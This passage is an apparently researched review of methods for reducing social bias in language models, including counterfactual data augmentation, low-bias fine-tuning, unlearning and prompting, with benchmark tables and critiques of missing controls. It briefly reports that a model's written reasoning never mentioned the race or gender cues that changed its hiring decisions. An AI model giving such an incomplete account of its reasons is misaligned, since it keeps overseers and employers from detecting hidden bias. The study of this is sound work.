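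This may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Solaiman and Dennison found that PALMS worked best on the largest models and suggested that bigger models would need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detoxify: training on self-generated text cut toxic outputs by 37% in a model with 8 billion weights but by only 27% in one with 530 billion. A large model has probably seen many thoughtful answers in its original training, so a few examples may be enough to make it answer that way more often, but they may not be enough to remove a tendency it learned from billions of words.

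Even in PALMS, 80 examples were not enough for every topic, since the gain on terrorism was small. Only ten of the 80 dealt with the model's known weaknesses, and all the rated answers were to questions like those in training. The result is good evidence that a small set of examples can change how a model answers questions, but much weaker evidence that it would make the model's stories or job advertisements less biased.

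## Experiments with rewritten text and an ordinary-text control

Editing existing text takes less work than writing answers by hand and discards less text than filtering. Researchers usually replace gendered words with neutral ones or swap masculine and feminine words. Many results look encouraging, but few experiments include a control model trained on ordinary text. Görge and colleagues included such controls, which usually improved at least as much on standard bias benchmarks as the models trained on edited text.

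### Replacing gendered words with neutral ones

To build a longer list of neutral replacements than earlier teams had used, Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with gendered prefixes or endings. "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "congressman" outnumbered "congresswoman" by more than ten to one. After discarding surnames, misspellings and false matches such as "ramen", they chose a neutral substitute for each remaining noun, such as "assassin" for "hitman" and "hunter" for "huntsman". Including plurals, the list has 692 pairs, compared with 91 in an earlier tool.

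They applied the replacements to news, Wikipedia and other web text and kept only the lines that changed. This left the Tiny Heap, a training set of 514,000 tokens. A second version also turned "he" and "she" into singular "they". They trained three small models, GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and RoBERTa, on each version for one or three passes through the data. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing text.

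The experiments used three benchmarks: CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias and HONEST. RedditBias compares how predictable a model finds sentences from Reddit about women with the same sentences about men. It gives a t-value, and negative values count as bias against women. HONEST measures how often a model completes prompts such as "the sister should work as a" with a hurtful word. The table shows the results for the version with singular "they" after three passes.

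| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 → 54.2 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0% → 12.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7 → 51.9 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9% → 9.3% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 → 49.0 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 3.5% → 2.8% |

CrowS-Pairs scores improved in all 12 fine-tuned models, HONEST scores in six and RedditBias scores in only two. Some of the CrowS-Pairs gains are small. The test has 262 pairs about gender, so GPT-2's improvement in the table amounts to seven pairs.

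Bartl and Leavy did not train a model on the unedited lines, so they could not tell how much of the change came from the neutral words. They also did not test general language ability. Mechanical replacement can change a sentence's meaning. In one of their examples, "He told newsmen at the scene" became "They told reporters at the scene", which most readers would take to mean that several people spoke.

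The fine-tuned GPT-2 seems to have learned to use singular "they" better than it learned to be gender-neutral. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave it pairs of sentences in which the first mentioned a person, such as a sportswoman or an athlete, and the second referred back to that person. The model favoured singular "they" even when the first sentence had made the person's gender clear, but masculine words were still the most likely to follow neutral nouns.

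In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) edited far less text, in some cases only ten passages. They worked with BERT, an older model that also fills in blanks, and picked the passages where its confidence in male and female words differed most. The table shows the results of training BERT on edited Wikipedia passages. The language score, from StereoSet, is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one.

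| Edit | Passages | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched BERT) | – | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| "he" → "he or she" and similar phrases | 10 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| "he" → "he or she" and similar phrases | 100 | 54.5 | 78.7 |
| "he" → "they" and similar words | 10 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| "he" → "they" and similar words | 100 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

The phrases reduced measured bias more but weakened language ability more, a loss that Thakur and colleagues attribute to odd-sounding sentences. The improvement in bias scores is also uncertain. For what appears to be the same set-up as the second row, their appendix gives a CrowS-Pairs score of 55.6, with a standard deviation across three training runs of 3.1, which is larger than the improvement.

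Thakur and colleagues got their best CrowS-Pairs score, 50.6, from the crudest edit, which replaced every gendered word with "person". The model's perplexity was exactly 1.0, meaning that it gave its predictions a probability of 1. It was trained only on the edited words, so it had probably learned to put "person" in every gap. Any remaining difference between the probabilities it gave "he" and "she" could then be close to arbitrary, which is enough for a score near 50. They also didn't train a model on the same passages without the edits.

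### How Görge and colleagues edited their text

Görge and colleagues started from the Small Heap, the 50-million-token collection from which Bartl and Leavy had extracted the Tiny Heap. Their "ordinary text" is therefore news, Wikipedia and other web pages, not job advertisements.

The experiments first required lists of words that refer to women and men. GPT-4.1 proposed candidates over 15 runs, and a person checked the ones that occurred most often in the text. The rules excluded words merely associated with a group, such as "nurse" for women. The final list had 142 pairs.

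The next step was to measure how evenly the text represents the groups. If $c_i$ is the number of words that refer to group $i$ and there are $M$ groups, the representation score is

$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} - \frac{1}{M}\right|$$

The Small Heap contained 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones. Female words made up 28.4% of the combined total, 21.6 percentage points below an even split, so the score was 0.216. The maximum score for two groups is 0.5.

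A filter then removed strongly worded stereotypes. A small language model flagged possible stereotypes, and a larger model described their grammar, such as whether each sentence was about a whole group or one person, and about a lasting trait or a single action. A formula turned these features into a score from 0 to 1, and the team dropped sentences that scored above a threshold. The filter was right on 80% of 134 sentences that people had labelled. Its errors included "he's a muslim somali immigrant", a plain statement about one man that scored 0.72. For gender, the filter removed about 13,500 of 510,000 relevant sentences, or less than 3%, so most of the editing happened in the last step.

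That step was counterfactual data augmentation in its one-sided form, in which the swapped sentence replaces the original. It turned male words into female ones, because male words were in the majority. The team tried two versions:

- **Simple swaps** changed eligible sentences with a probability of 50%.
- **Context-aware swaps** skipped sentences that looked historical or political, let a language model choose most of the replacement words, and had a language model reject results that were ungrammatical or factually wrong. This version also estimated how many swaps would balance the text.

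Simple swaps changed about 190,000 sentences and lowered the representation score to 0.121. Context-aware swaps changed only 80,000 but lowered it further, to 0.080, probably because the simple swaps overshot. Changing at least one male word to a female one in each of 190,000 sentences raises the female share of gendered words to at least 51%, so the remaining imbalance must favour women, whose share would be about 62%. After the context-aware swaps, male words probably still made up about 58%.

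### What the control showed

The team used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 (0.6 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), making ten passes through about 19 million tokens. These models are much more capable than GPT-2 but small by the standards of late 2026. The control text was unedited sentences that mentioned gender. The team also tested Bartl and Leavy's neutral rewriting, applied to the whole Small Heap.

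The table gives the results for the largest model. In this version of BBQ, the model writes its own answers to questions that the text leaves open, and the score measures how far those answers lean towards stereotypes.

| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | HONEST (ideal 0) | BBQ (ideal 0) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −4.75 | 0.641 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.600 |
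| Ordinary text | −1.16 | 0.603 | 0.124 | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| Neutral rewriting | −1.47 | 0.641 | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.549 |
| Simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.631 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.540 |
| Context-aware swaps | −1.55 | 0.625 | 0.121 | 0.077 | 0.546 |

All four bias scores improved with the edited text, but ordinary text did better on three of them, and the difference on HONEST was tiny. The first and last rows alone are therefore not enough to show that the editing worked. Neutral rewriting did worse than ordinary text on all four scores.

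Results for the smaller models were similar. Across three models and four benchmarks, fine-tuning on context-aware text gave better scores than no fine-tuning in nine of 12 comparisons, but better scores than fine-tuning on ordinary text in only four. Much of the apparent debiasing therefore came from fine-tuning itself, as the weaker control in PALMS had already suggested.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. A t-value between about −2 and 2 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. All the fine-tuned versions fall in that range on RedditBias, so their results show no clear bias and can't be used to rank them. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 320 pairs and, if so, ordinary text and context-aware swaps differ by seven pairs. The team report one result per condition, with a fixed random seed and no error bars. Their table lists the same BBQ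 score for both untouched Llama models, which may be a copying error.

It is unclear why ordinary text would lower bias scores. The models may have become worse at predicting Reddit posts after ten passes through news and encyclopedia articles. That could make their perplexity vary more from sentence to sentence, which would shrink the t-value even if the average gap between sentences about women and men stayed the same. Görge and colleagues did not test this, but the fall in HellaSwag accuracy shows that fine-tuning damaged the Llama models. The largest lost between 5 and 6.5 percentage points whichever text it trained on, so the edits were not the main cause of the loss.

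Ordinary fine-tuning does not always reduce bias. In *GRADIEND* (2025), training on an unrelated task, working out what a pronoun refers to, generally lowered bias scores, but not for GPT-2 or DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In *Robust Debias* (2026), Gandhi, Singh and Hegde start from the concern that standard fine-tuning often makes BERT-type models more biased. If ordinary text can either raise or lower bias, researchers need to measure its effect for each model and dataset. Görge and colleagues recommend always reporting results for the untouched model, the model trained on the original data and the model trained on the debiased data.

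### The occupation task and over-correction

The edits had a much clearer effect on Görge and colleagues' occupation task, the sentence-completion test with prompts such as "The nurse is a". The team generated 100 completions for each of ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male jobs, and evaluated them with the representation score they had used for the training text.

For male-stereotyped jobs, the untouched Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.290 in favour of men. Training on ordinary text raised this slightly to 0.304, while training on text with context-aware swaps reduced it to 0.026, which is almost perfect balance. Ordinary text slightly increased the male lead in all three models, so the edited data looks better compared with this control than with the untouched models.

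The results for female-stereotyped jobs were worse. The model scored 0.211 in favour of women before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary text lowered this to 0.100, while fine-tuning on text with context-aware swaps raised it to 0.245. The next table converts all the scores into the percentage of gendered completions that were female. In each cell, the first number is for female-stereotyped jobs and the second is for male-stereotyped jobs. The ideal is 50 for both.

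| Training text | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78 / 36 | 73 / 25 | 71 / 21 |
| Ordinary text | 85 / 29 | 72 / 19 | 60 / 20 |
| Neutral rewriting | 86 / 46 | 66 / 22 | 55 / 23 |
| Simple swaps | 98 / 85 | 88 / 59 | 85 / 64 |
| Context-aware swaps | 95 / 65 | 87 / 51 | 74 / 47 |

Swapping raised the share of female completions for both male- and female-stereotyped jobs. In the smallest model, the shift went far past an even split, and after simple swaps even male-stereotyped jobs got 85% female completions. Simple swaps over-corrected more than context-aware ones in every model, which would be expected if simple swaps had left the training text with a surplus of female words.

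The swaps added women across both kinds of job, but they also weakened the link between job and gender. In the largest model, the gap between the two kinds of job was 50 percentage points before training, 40 after ordinary text and 27 after context-aware swaps. The general shift towards women partly hid this change for the female-stereotyped jobs.

One-sided swapping makes that tilt hard to avoid. It turns "The engineer said he was late" into a sentence about a woman, which works against the stereotype, but it does the same to "The nurse said he was late", leaving even fewer male nurses in the training text. Görge and colleagues also attribute the result to having made counterfactuals only for the disadvantaged group. They did not try swapping in both directions or choosing the direction according to the job, either of which might avoid the problem.

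The occupation task measures almost exactly what the swaps changed, which is how often the text mentions women and men. The edits made no consistent difference on the standard benchmarks, which test other things, such as hurtful completions and answers to ambiguous questions. The job-advertisement experiment also measured the property the team had used to choose the examples, and low-bias data again did clearly better than ordinary data. Editing or selecting text seems to change the property that researchers target, but there is little sign so far that the benefit spreads to other kinds of bias.

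### What swapping does to the text

To check the quality of the edited text, one person judged 100 sentences for each method and each characteristic. A decision counted as correct if the swapped sentence was sound or if the method had rightly left the sentence unchanged.

| Characteristic | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, context-aware | Fall in representation score, simple | Fall in representation score, context-aware |
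|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

For gender, the context-aware method was better on both counts. For age and religion, it made fewer mistakes mainly because it changed only 2% of the sentences about age and 6% of those about religion. Görge and colleagues explain that a pronoun is often irrelevant to the point of a sentence, whereas writers rarely mention someone's age or religion unless it matters.

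Their examples show how swaps go wrong. In a complaint that a baseball statistics system is "spoiling our children", the simple method replaced "children" with "midlevels" and the context-aware one replaced it with "millennials". A Lutheran credit union became Jewish. In a report about a teacher who lost her job at a Catholic school after an obituary named her female partner, the school became Hindu. The new sentence is grammatical, but it wrongly attributes what happened at a Catholic school to a different religious group.

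The language model used for checking did not catch these cases, perhaps partly because of its instructions. One of the examples the team gave it of a good, natural choice was "The Jewish monk meditated daily."

The safeguards would also work poorly on job advertisements. To protect historical facts, the context-aware method skips any sentence that contains a year up to 2029 or a word from a list that includes "government" and "administration". It would therefore skip a sentence that mentions a closing date in 2026 or experience in business administration.

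Bad swaps had little visible effect on the models' general ability. HellaSwag accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between simple and context-aware text in all three models. But HellaSwag does not measure whether a model has learned false facts or an awkward style, and Görge and colleagues did not ask people to rate the fine-tuned models' writing.

### Two attempts to protect language ability

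In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) think swapping gendered words harms models because the resulting sentences differ too much from natural text. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps these words in news commentary and then has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each sentence with more context.

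The team also use the model they are debiasing to filter its training data. For each rewritten sentence, they sample several rephrasings and group those with the same meaning. If the probability is spread over many meanings, the sentence is probably ambiguous or hard for the small model to learn from. They discard the 30% of sentences with the most uncertainty and train on the rest.

| Model and training text | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Language score |
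|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untouched | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, untouched | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

BERT lost 11.5 points of language ability after plain swaps but only 1.2 after Context-CDA. For GPT-2, the losses were 7.9 and 2.2 points. These results support the idea that natural-sounding text harms language ability less. Context-CDA's advantage in reducing bias was much smaller, and on CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 scored slightly closer to 50 after plain swaps.

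However, Parihar and colleagues had no ordinary-text control, which would have been a model trained on the original commentary. They compared Context-CDA with the untouched model and with plain swaps. Another useful control would have been a model trained on Llama's rewrites of the unswapped sentences, since Llama's fluent prose might lower bias scores without any swapping. They tested three more models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but show those results only in graphs.

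Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, changed the training objective as well as the data. Ordinary fine-tuning can only make its examples more probable. Their method, BiasUnlearn, also makes stereotypical sentences less probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

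where $P_0$ is the original model, $P_\theta$ the model in training, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the stereotype becomes less probable than it was originally. It levels off once the probability is very low, so training does not keep pushing with full force.

A second term raises the probability of anti-stereotypical sentences, and a third keeps the model close to the original on unrelated text. To prevent over-correction, the team mix some anti-stereotypes into the sentences to be forgotten. They also swap the two sets whenever the score for a type of bias drops below 50.

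On Llama 3 8B, BiasUnlearn lowered the overall StereoSet bias score from 67.7 to 51.7 and the language score by only 0.4 points. Across the four models tested, the bias score ended between 49.9 and 51.7, and the language score fell by at most 1.4 points. In a separate test on GPT-2 Large, removing the third term lowered the bias score to 43.1, well below the balanced score of 50, and removing the second term lowered the language score from 93.0 to 57.7.

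These results are again somewhat circular because the training sentences also come from StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs is a better check, and Llama 3's gender score on it improved from 60.3 to 49.6. Whether a model looks over-corrected can depend on the benchmark. After fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences alone, Llama 3 scored 40.1 for gender on CrowS-Pairs, which suggests over-correction, but 69.1 on StereoSet, which suggests it still strongly favoured stereotypes.

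Liu and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary text either. Their closest comparison was standard fine-tuning of Llama 3 on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, which reduced bias less than BiasUnlearn did, though they show this only in a graph. Such a balanced set is a useful comparison because it has the same format and subjects as the debiasing data without favouring either side.

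Liu and colleagues also tested BiasUnlearn on an instruction-tuned model. They trained the LoRA correction on the base version of Llama 3 8B and then added it, unchanged, to the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had left the stereotypes almost as strong as in the base model, as measured by StereoSet. With the correction, the StereoSet bias score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, and a rating of the model's answers to general questions fell from 7.83 to 7.71 out of 10.

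### Edited examples on instruction-tuned models

Standard fine-tuning on low-bias examples has worked less well on such models. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) re-tested SynDebias, a 2024 method that trains on synthetic debiasing examples, using three small instruction-tuned models.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1 → 59.4 | 67.5 → 68.3 |
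| Qwen3 4B | 57.5 → 58.8 | 67.5 → 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.4 → 64.7 | 70.7 → 74.4 |

All six scores got slightly worse. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and Lan and colleagues were promoting a new method, so they had little reason to optimize this older one. They also did not train the models on comparable ordinary text, so fine-tuning itself could have worsened the scores, with the low-bias examples partly offsetting the harm. Still, the results provide no evidence that synthetic low-bias examples reduce stereotypes in these models.

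Their own method, Acmite, trains the model to give the same answer whether or not a stereotype appears in the prompt. It did better, but unevenly, with CrowS-Pairs scores falling from 59.1 to 55.6 on Phi-4-mini and only from 57.5 to 56.3 on Qwen3. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 had almost no measured bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions, scoring 0.14 where 0 is ideal, even though its StereoSet score was 67.5. A developer who tested the model only on such questions might conclude that it needed no correction.

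## Prompts against fine-tuning on newer models

In the 2022 job-advertisement experiment, asking GPT-3 for unbiased text lowered its bias score by only 1.3% on average. Many newer, instruction-tuned models respond much more strongly to such requests, but they do so unevenly and sometimes overcorrect. Nobody appears to have repeated the job-advertisement comparison on a current model, so the newer evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, ratings and simulated hiring decisions.

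### The case for prompting first

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test of whether a model can avoid bias on request. The researchers used chat models with 810 million to 175 billion weights, which the AI company Anthropic had trained on human feedback to give answers that people prefer.

The researchers asked each BBQ question in three ways: on its own, with a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, and with that sentence plus a step in which the model first wrote about how to avoid stereotypes. On questions without enough information to answer, the sentence alone cut the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and the sentence and the writing step together cut it by about 84%. The researchers did not define bias in the prompt or explain how they would measure it.

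The largest model could also follow opposite requests. When it filled in pronouns for people in various occupations, its use of "she" had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job. When it was asked to reason first and avoid stereotypes, it mostly switched to "they", and the correlation fell to about zero. When it was given the real percentages and asked to match them, the correlation rose to nearly 1.

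Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to reduce bias on request appears at about 22 billion weights. On BBQ, however, their smaller models showed almost no bias, so there was little to reduce. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions the ability itself, arguing that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback.

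Requests change the answers of small models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on BBQ questions about gender, nationality and religion. The right answer is "unknown" if the question is ambiguous, and is given in the text if the question is clear.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B: clear | Llama 3.2 3B: ambiguous | Llama 3.2 3B: clear |
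|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 54.5% | 91.2% | 59.0% | 84.6% |
| Instruction before the question | 75.1% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| Model reviews its first answer for bias | 87.7% | 73.0% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| Auto-Debias (changes the weights) | 54.6% | 91.1% | 58.5% | 84.6% |

Anyone can write a one-line instruction, and deleting it restores the model's original behavior. But the instruction can also make answers worse. Both prompting methods made the models more likely to answer "unknown", including when the text had just given the answer.

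The same instruction also raised Llama 3.1's gender score on StereoSet from 77.3 to 81.9, further from the ideal of 50. Reviewing the first answer had a worse effect on a pronoun test, increasing the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices from 25 to 71 percentage points.

Auto-Debias, the only training method in the comparison, changed almost nothing. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning on low-bias text, because researchers designed Auto-Debias in 2022 for older models that fill in blanks. Lin and colleagues were also promoting a third approach, which changes the activity of particular neurons.

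### Which prompting strategies reduce bias

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of strategies on four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Its main test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. Half the sentences have a definite answer, and the other half are ambiguous.

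For each of $K = 40$ occupations, the researchers compared how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, $r_k(\text{he})$, and when it was female, $r_k(\text{she})$. They then averaged the sizes of the differences:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left| r_k(\text{he}) - r_k(\text{she}) \right|$$

The table gives the results for the smaller Llama model. Accuracy covers only the sentences with a definite answer.

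| Prompt | Bias (ideal 0%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| Request to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Model answers, then answers again | 29.6% | 93.6% |
| Instruction, then self-reflection | 28.5% | 92.0% |
| Assigned role, then self-reflection | 28.6% | 93.8% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7% | 90.3% |
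| Statement that *all* people in a job defy its stereotype | 18.1% | 87.9% |
| Statement that *most* people in a job defy its stereotype | 9.3% | 96.0% |

Four strategies scored slightly worse than the plain question, with bias between 28.5% and 29.6%. When Sivakumar and colleagues added irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" as a control, bias averaged 28.9%, so the four strategies were probably useless rather than harmful.

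The placeholder method cut bias by about four fifths but lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Telling the model that most flautists are men, for example, also worked well and slightly raised accuracy. Telling it that *all* flautists are men over-corrected, lowering accuracy from 98% to 80% on sentences that fit the stereotype and raising it from 91% to 95% on those that went against it. Both versions require the user to know each stereotype in advance and to tell the model something untrue.

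No strategy worked consistently on all four models. Sivakumar and colleagues measured each strategy's effect by correlating a model's bias after prompting with the bias in its next-word probabilities, across occupations. The placeholder method lowered the correlation to 0.69 for the smaller Llama, but it stayed at 0.88 for the larger one, 0.93 for Falcon and 0.95 for Mistral.

The researchers conclude from such correlations that bias persists after prompting. But a correlation describes the pattern of a bias, not its size. A prompt that halved the bias for every occupation would still give a correlation of 1. In the larger Llama, just asking the question in a multiple-choice format cut average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, yet the correlation was still 0.94.

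The team also put worked examples in the smaller Llama's prompt. With 100 examples that went against stereotypes, bias fell from 27.8% to 20.6% and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.5%. Bias fell further, to 15.1%, when more of the examples covered the occupations with the strongest bias. With 100 examples that fitted stereotypes, bias rose from 27.8% to 30.6%. As with fine-tuning, the model shifted towards the pattern in the examples.

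### Anti-bias instructions in hiring tasks

Benchmarks give a model one short question at a time, while an employer's prompt may include a company profile, a list of requirements and a long résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in these longer prompts. They gave models résumés that differed only in details suggesting race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Their four instructions ranged from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

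With simple prompts, the instructions left almost no gap between groups. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. With Meta's details included, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

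Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

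The anti-bias instructions may have contributed to this over-correction. All the main comparisons included such an instruction, so they cannot show what the models would have done without it. Ganguli and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction in a task about admitting law students to a class. Their largest model favoured White students by 3 percentage points without an instruction and Black students by 7 points with an instruction and reasoning.

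An employer could not have found this bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender cue changed, and the model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

The bias that an instruction must correct has also changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models as résumé screeners. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. An instruction that would have helped in 2023 might make a newer model overcorrect.

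Newer models still show differences in other tasks. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector. Changing one detail about a person, such as caste, gender or home region, shifted the suggested figure by 20.2% on average. Some of that shift may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, because the measure counts every difference, whichever group it favours.

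Fairness instructions have had uneven effects on job recommendations. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three such instructions on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It measured how much the recommendations changed when the prompt replaced "this user" with a pronoun or a phrase such as "a senior citizen". In the best case, an instruction made Llama 3.1 treat age groups 74% more evenly. In Gemma 2, all three instructions nearly tripled the disparity in job recommendations between "her", "him" and "them".

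*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports that neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons reliably reduced gender bias in hiring. The study tested old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and its measure is poorly suited to judging whether a prompt reduces bias. The measure averages one minus the p-value of each comparison, so it reflects how easy a difference is to detect. With thousands of answers, a prompt could halve a large gap and barely change the score. A clearer result is that asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

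A longer prompt did not solve the problem either. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models read 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. One prompt described a recruiter under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and the other described a senior expert with fairness training who used standardised methods. The table shows how much higher the models' suggested salaries were for the male version.

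| Model | Ordinary recruiter | Senior expert with fairness training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The two descriptions also differ in experience and working methods, so these changes do not isolate the effect of fairness training.

This study is one of the few to examine prose as well as decisions, because the models also wrote short recommendations. The team varied the wording of 300 résumés separately from the candidate's name, title and pronouns. When a résumé used stereotypically feminine descriptions, such as "empathetic" instead of "decisive", most models used more adjectives associated with warmth. For Mistral, the share of these adjectives rose by 5.3 percentage points in the recruiter's role and 5.6 in the expert's. The mention of fairness training did not stop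 Mistral from picking up gendered wording. The same could happen if an employer pastes an old advertisement into a prompt and asks for a new one.

### A direct comparison on dialect

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared an instruction with fine-tuning on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and the other in standard American English. The model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, both alone and side by side with the other tweet in its pair.

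Before debiasing, the model generally rated the standard English tweets higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 80% of the pairs using LoRA. The target for both tweets in a pair was the model's original rating of the standard English one. As an alternative to fine-tuning, they used a prompt that asked for fair and unbiased ratings across the two dialects.

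When the model rated tweets one at a time, fine-tuning reduced the measured bias on about half the traits. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but its results section says that bias increased on both. When the model rated tweets side by side, the results section reports less bias on four traits and more on eight. All the training examples were ratings of single tweets, so what the model learned may not have generalized to comparisons.

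The measure may also exaggerate the failures. Kondapally and colleagues used an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference between the two ratings in a pair and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Training a model to give equal ratings can shrink both numbers. Suppose that the average difference is 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1, so $d$ is 0.30. After training, 90% of pairs get equal ratings and the other 10% differ by one point in the same direction. The average difference has fallen by two thirds, to 0.1, but the standard deviation is now 0.3 and $d$ has risen to 0.33.

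Prompting reduced bias in the side-by-side setting and on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, and it sometimes did better than fine-tuning. But its results varied more with the wording of the prompt and from run to run, so Kondapally and colleagues consider fine-tuning more dependable. Researchers would need to repeat the fine-tuning several times to confirm this, since training runs can also differ.

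The comparison is useful but only loosely related to low-bias text. It tested how the model judged other people's writing, not how the model wrote, and the training examples taught it which scores to give. A model could learn to rate two dialects equally and still write stereotyped job advertisements.

### Three kinds of prompt

"Prompting" can mean adding a short instruction, a set of worked examples or a long style guide. Results for one do not carry over to the others. An instruction relies on what the model already associates with "unbiased". Worked examples show the desired output, much as fine-tuning data do. A style guide can specify which words to avoid, how to describe requirements and what an ordinary advertisement includes.

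| Kind of prompt | Evidence on newer models | Compared with fine-tuning on bias? | Compared on both bias and realism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | Many tests, with mixed results | Yes, by Kondapally and colleagues | Only on GPT-3, in 2022 |
| Worked examples | Up to 100 examples, tested by Sivakumar and colleagues | No known study | No known study |
| Long style guide | Little; Keita and colleagues' role descriptions come closest | No known study | No known study |

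No known study has compared any kind of prompt with fine-tuning on both bias and realism in a current model. The most informative missing test would compare a current model given a few dozen low-bias advertisements in its prompt with a copy fine-tuned on the same advertisements. Because both would use the same examples, any difference in the results would come from the method.

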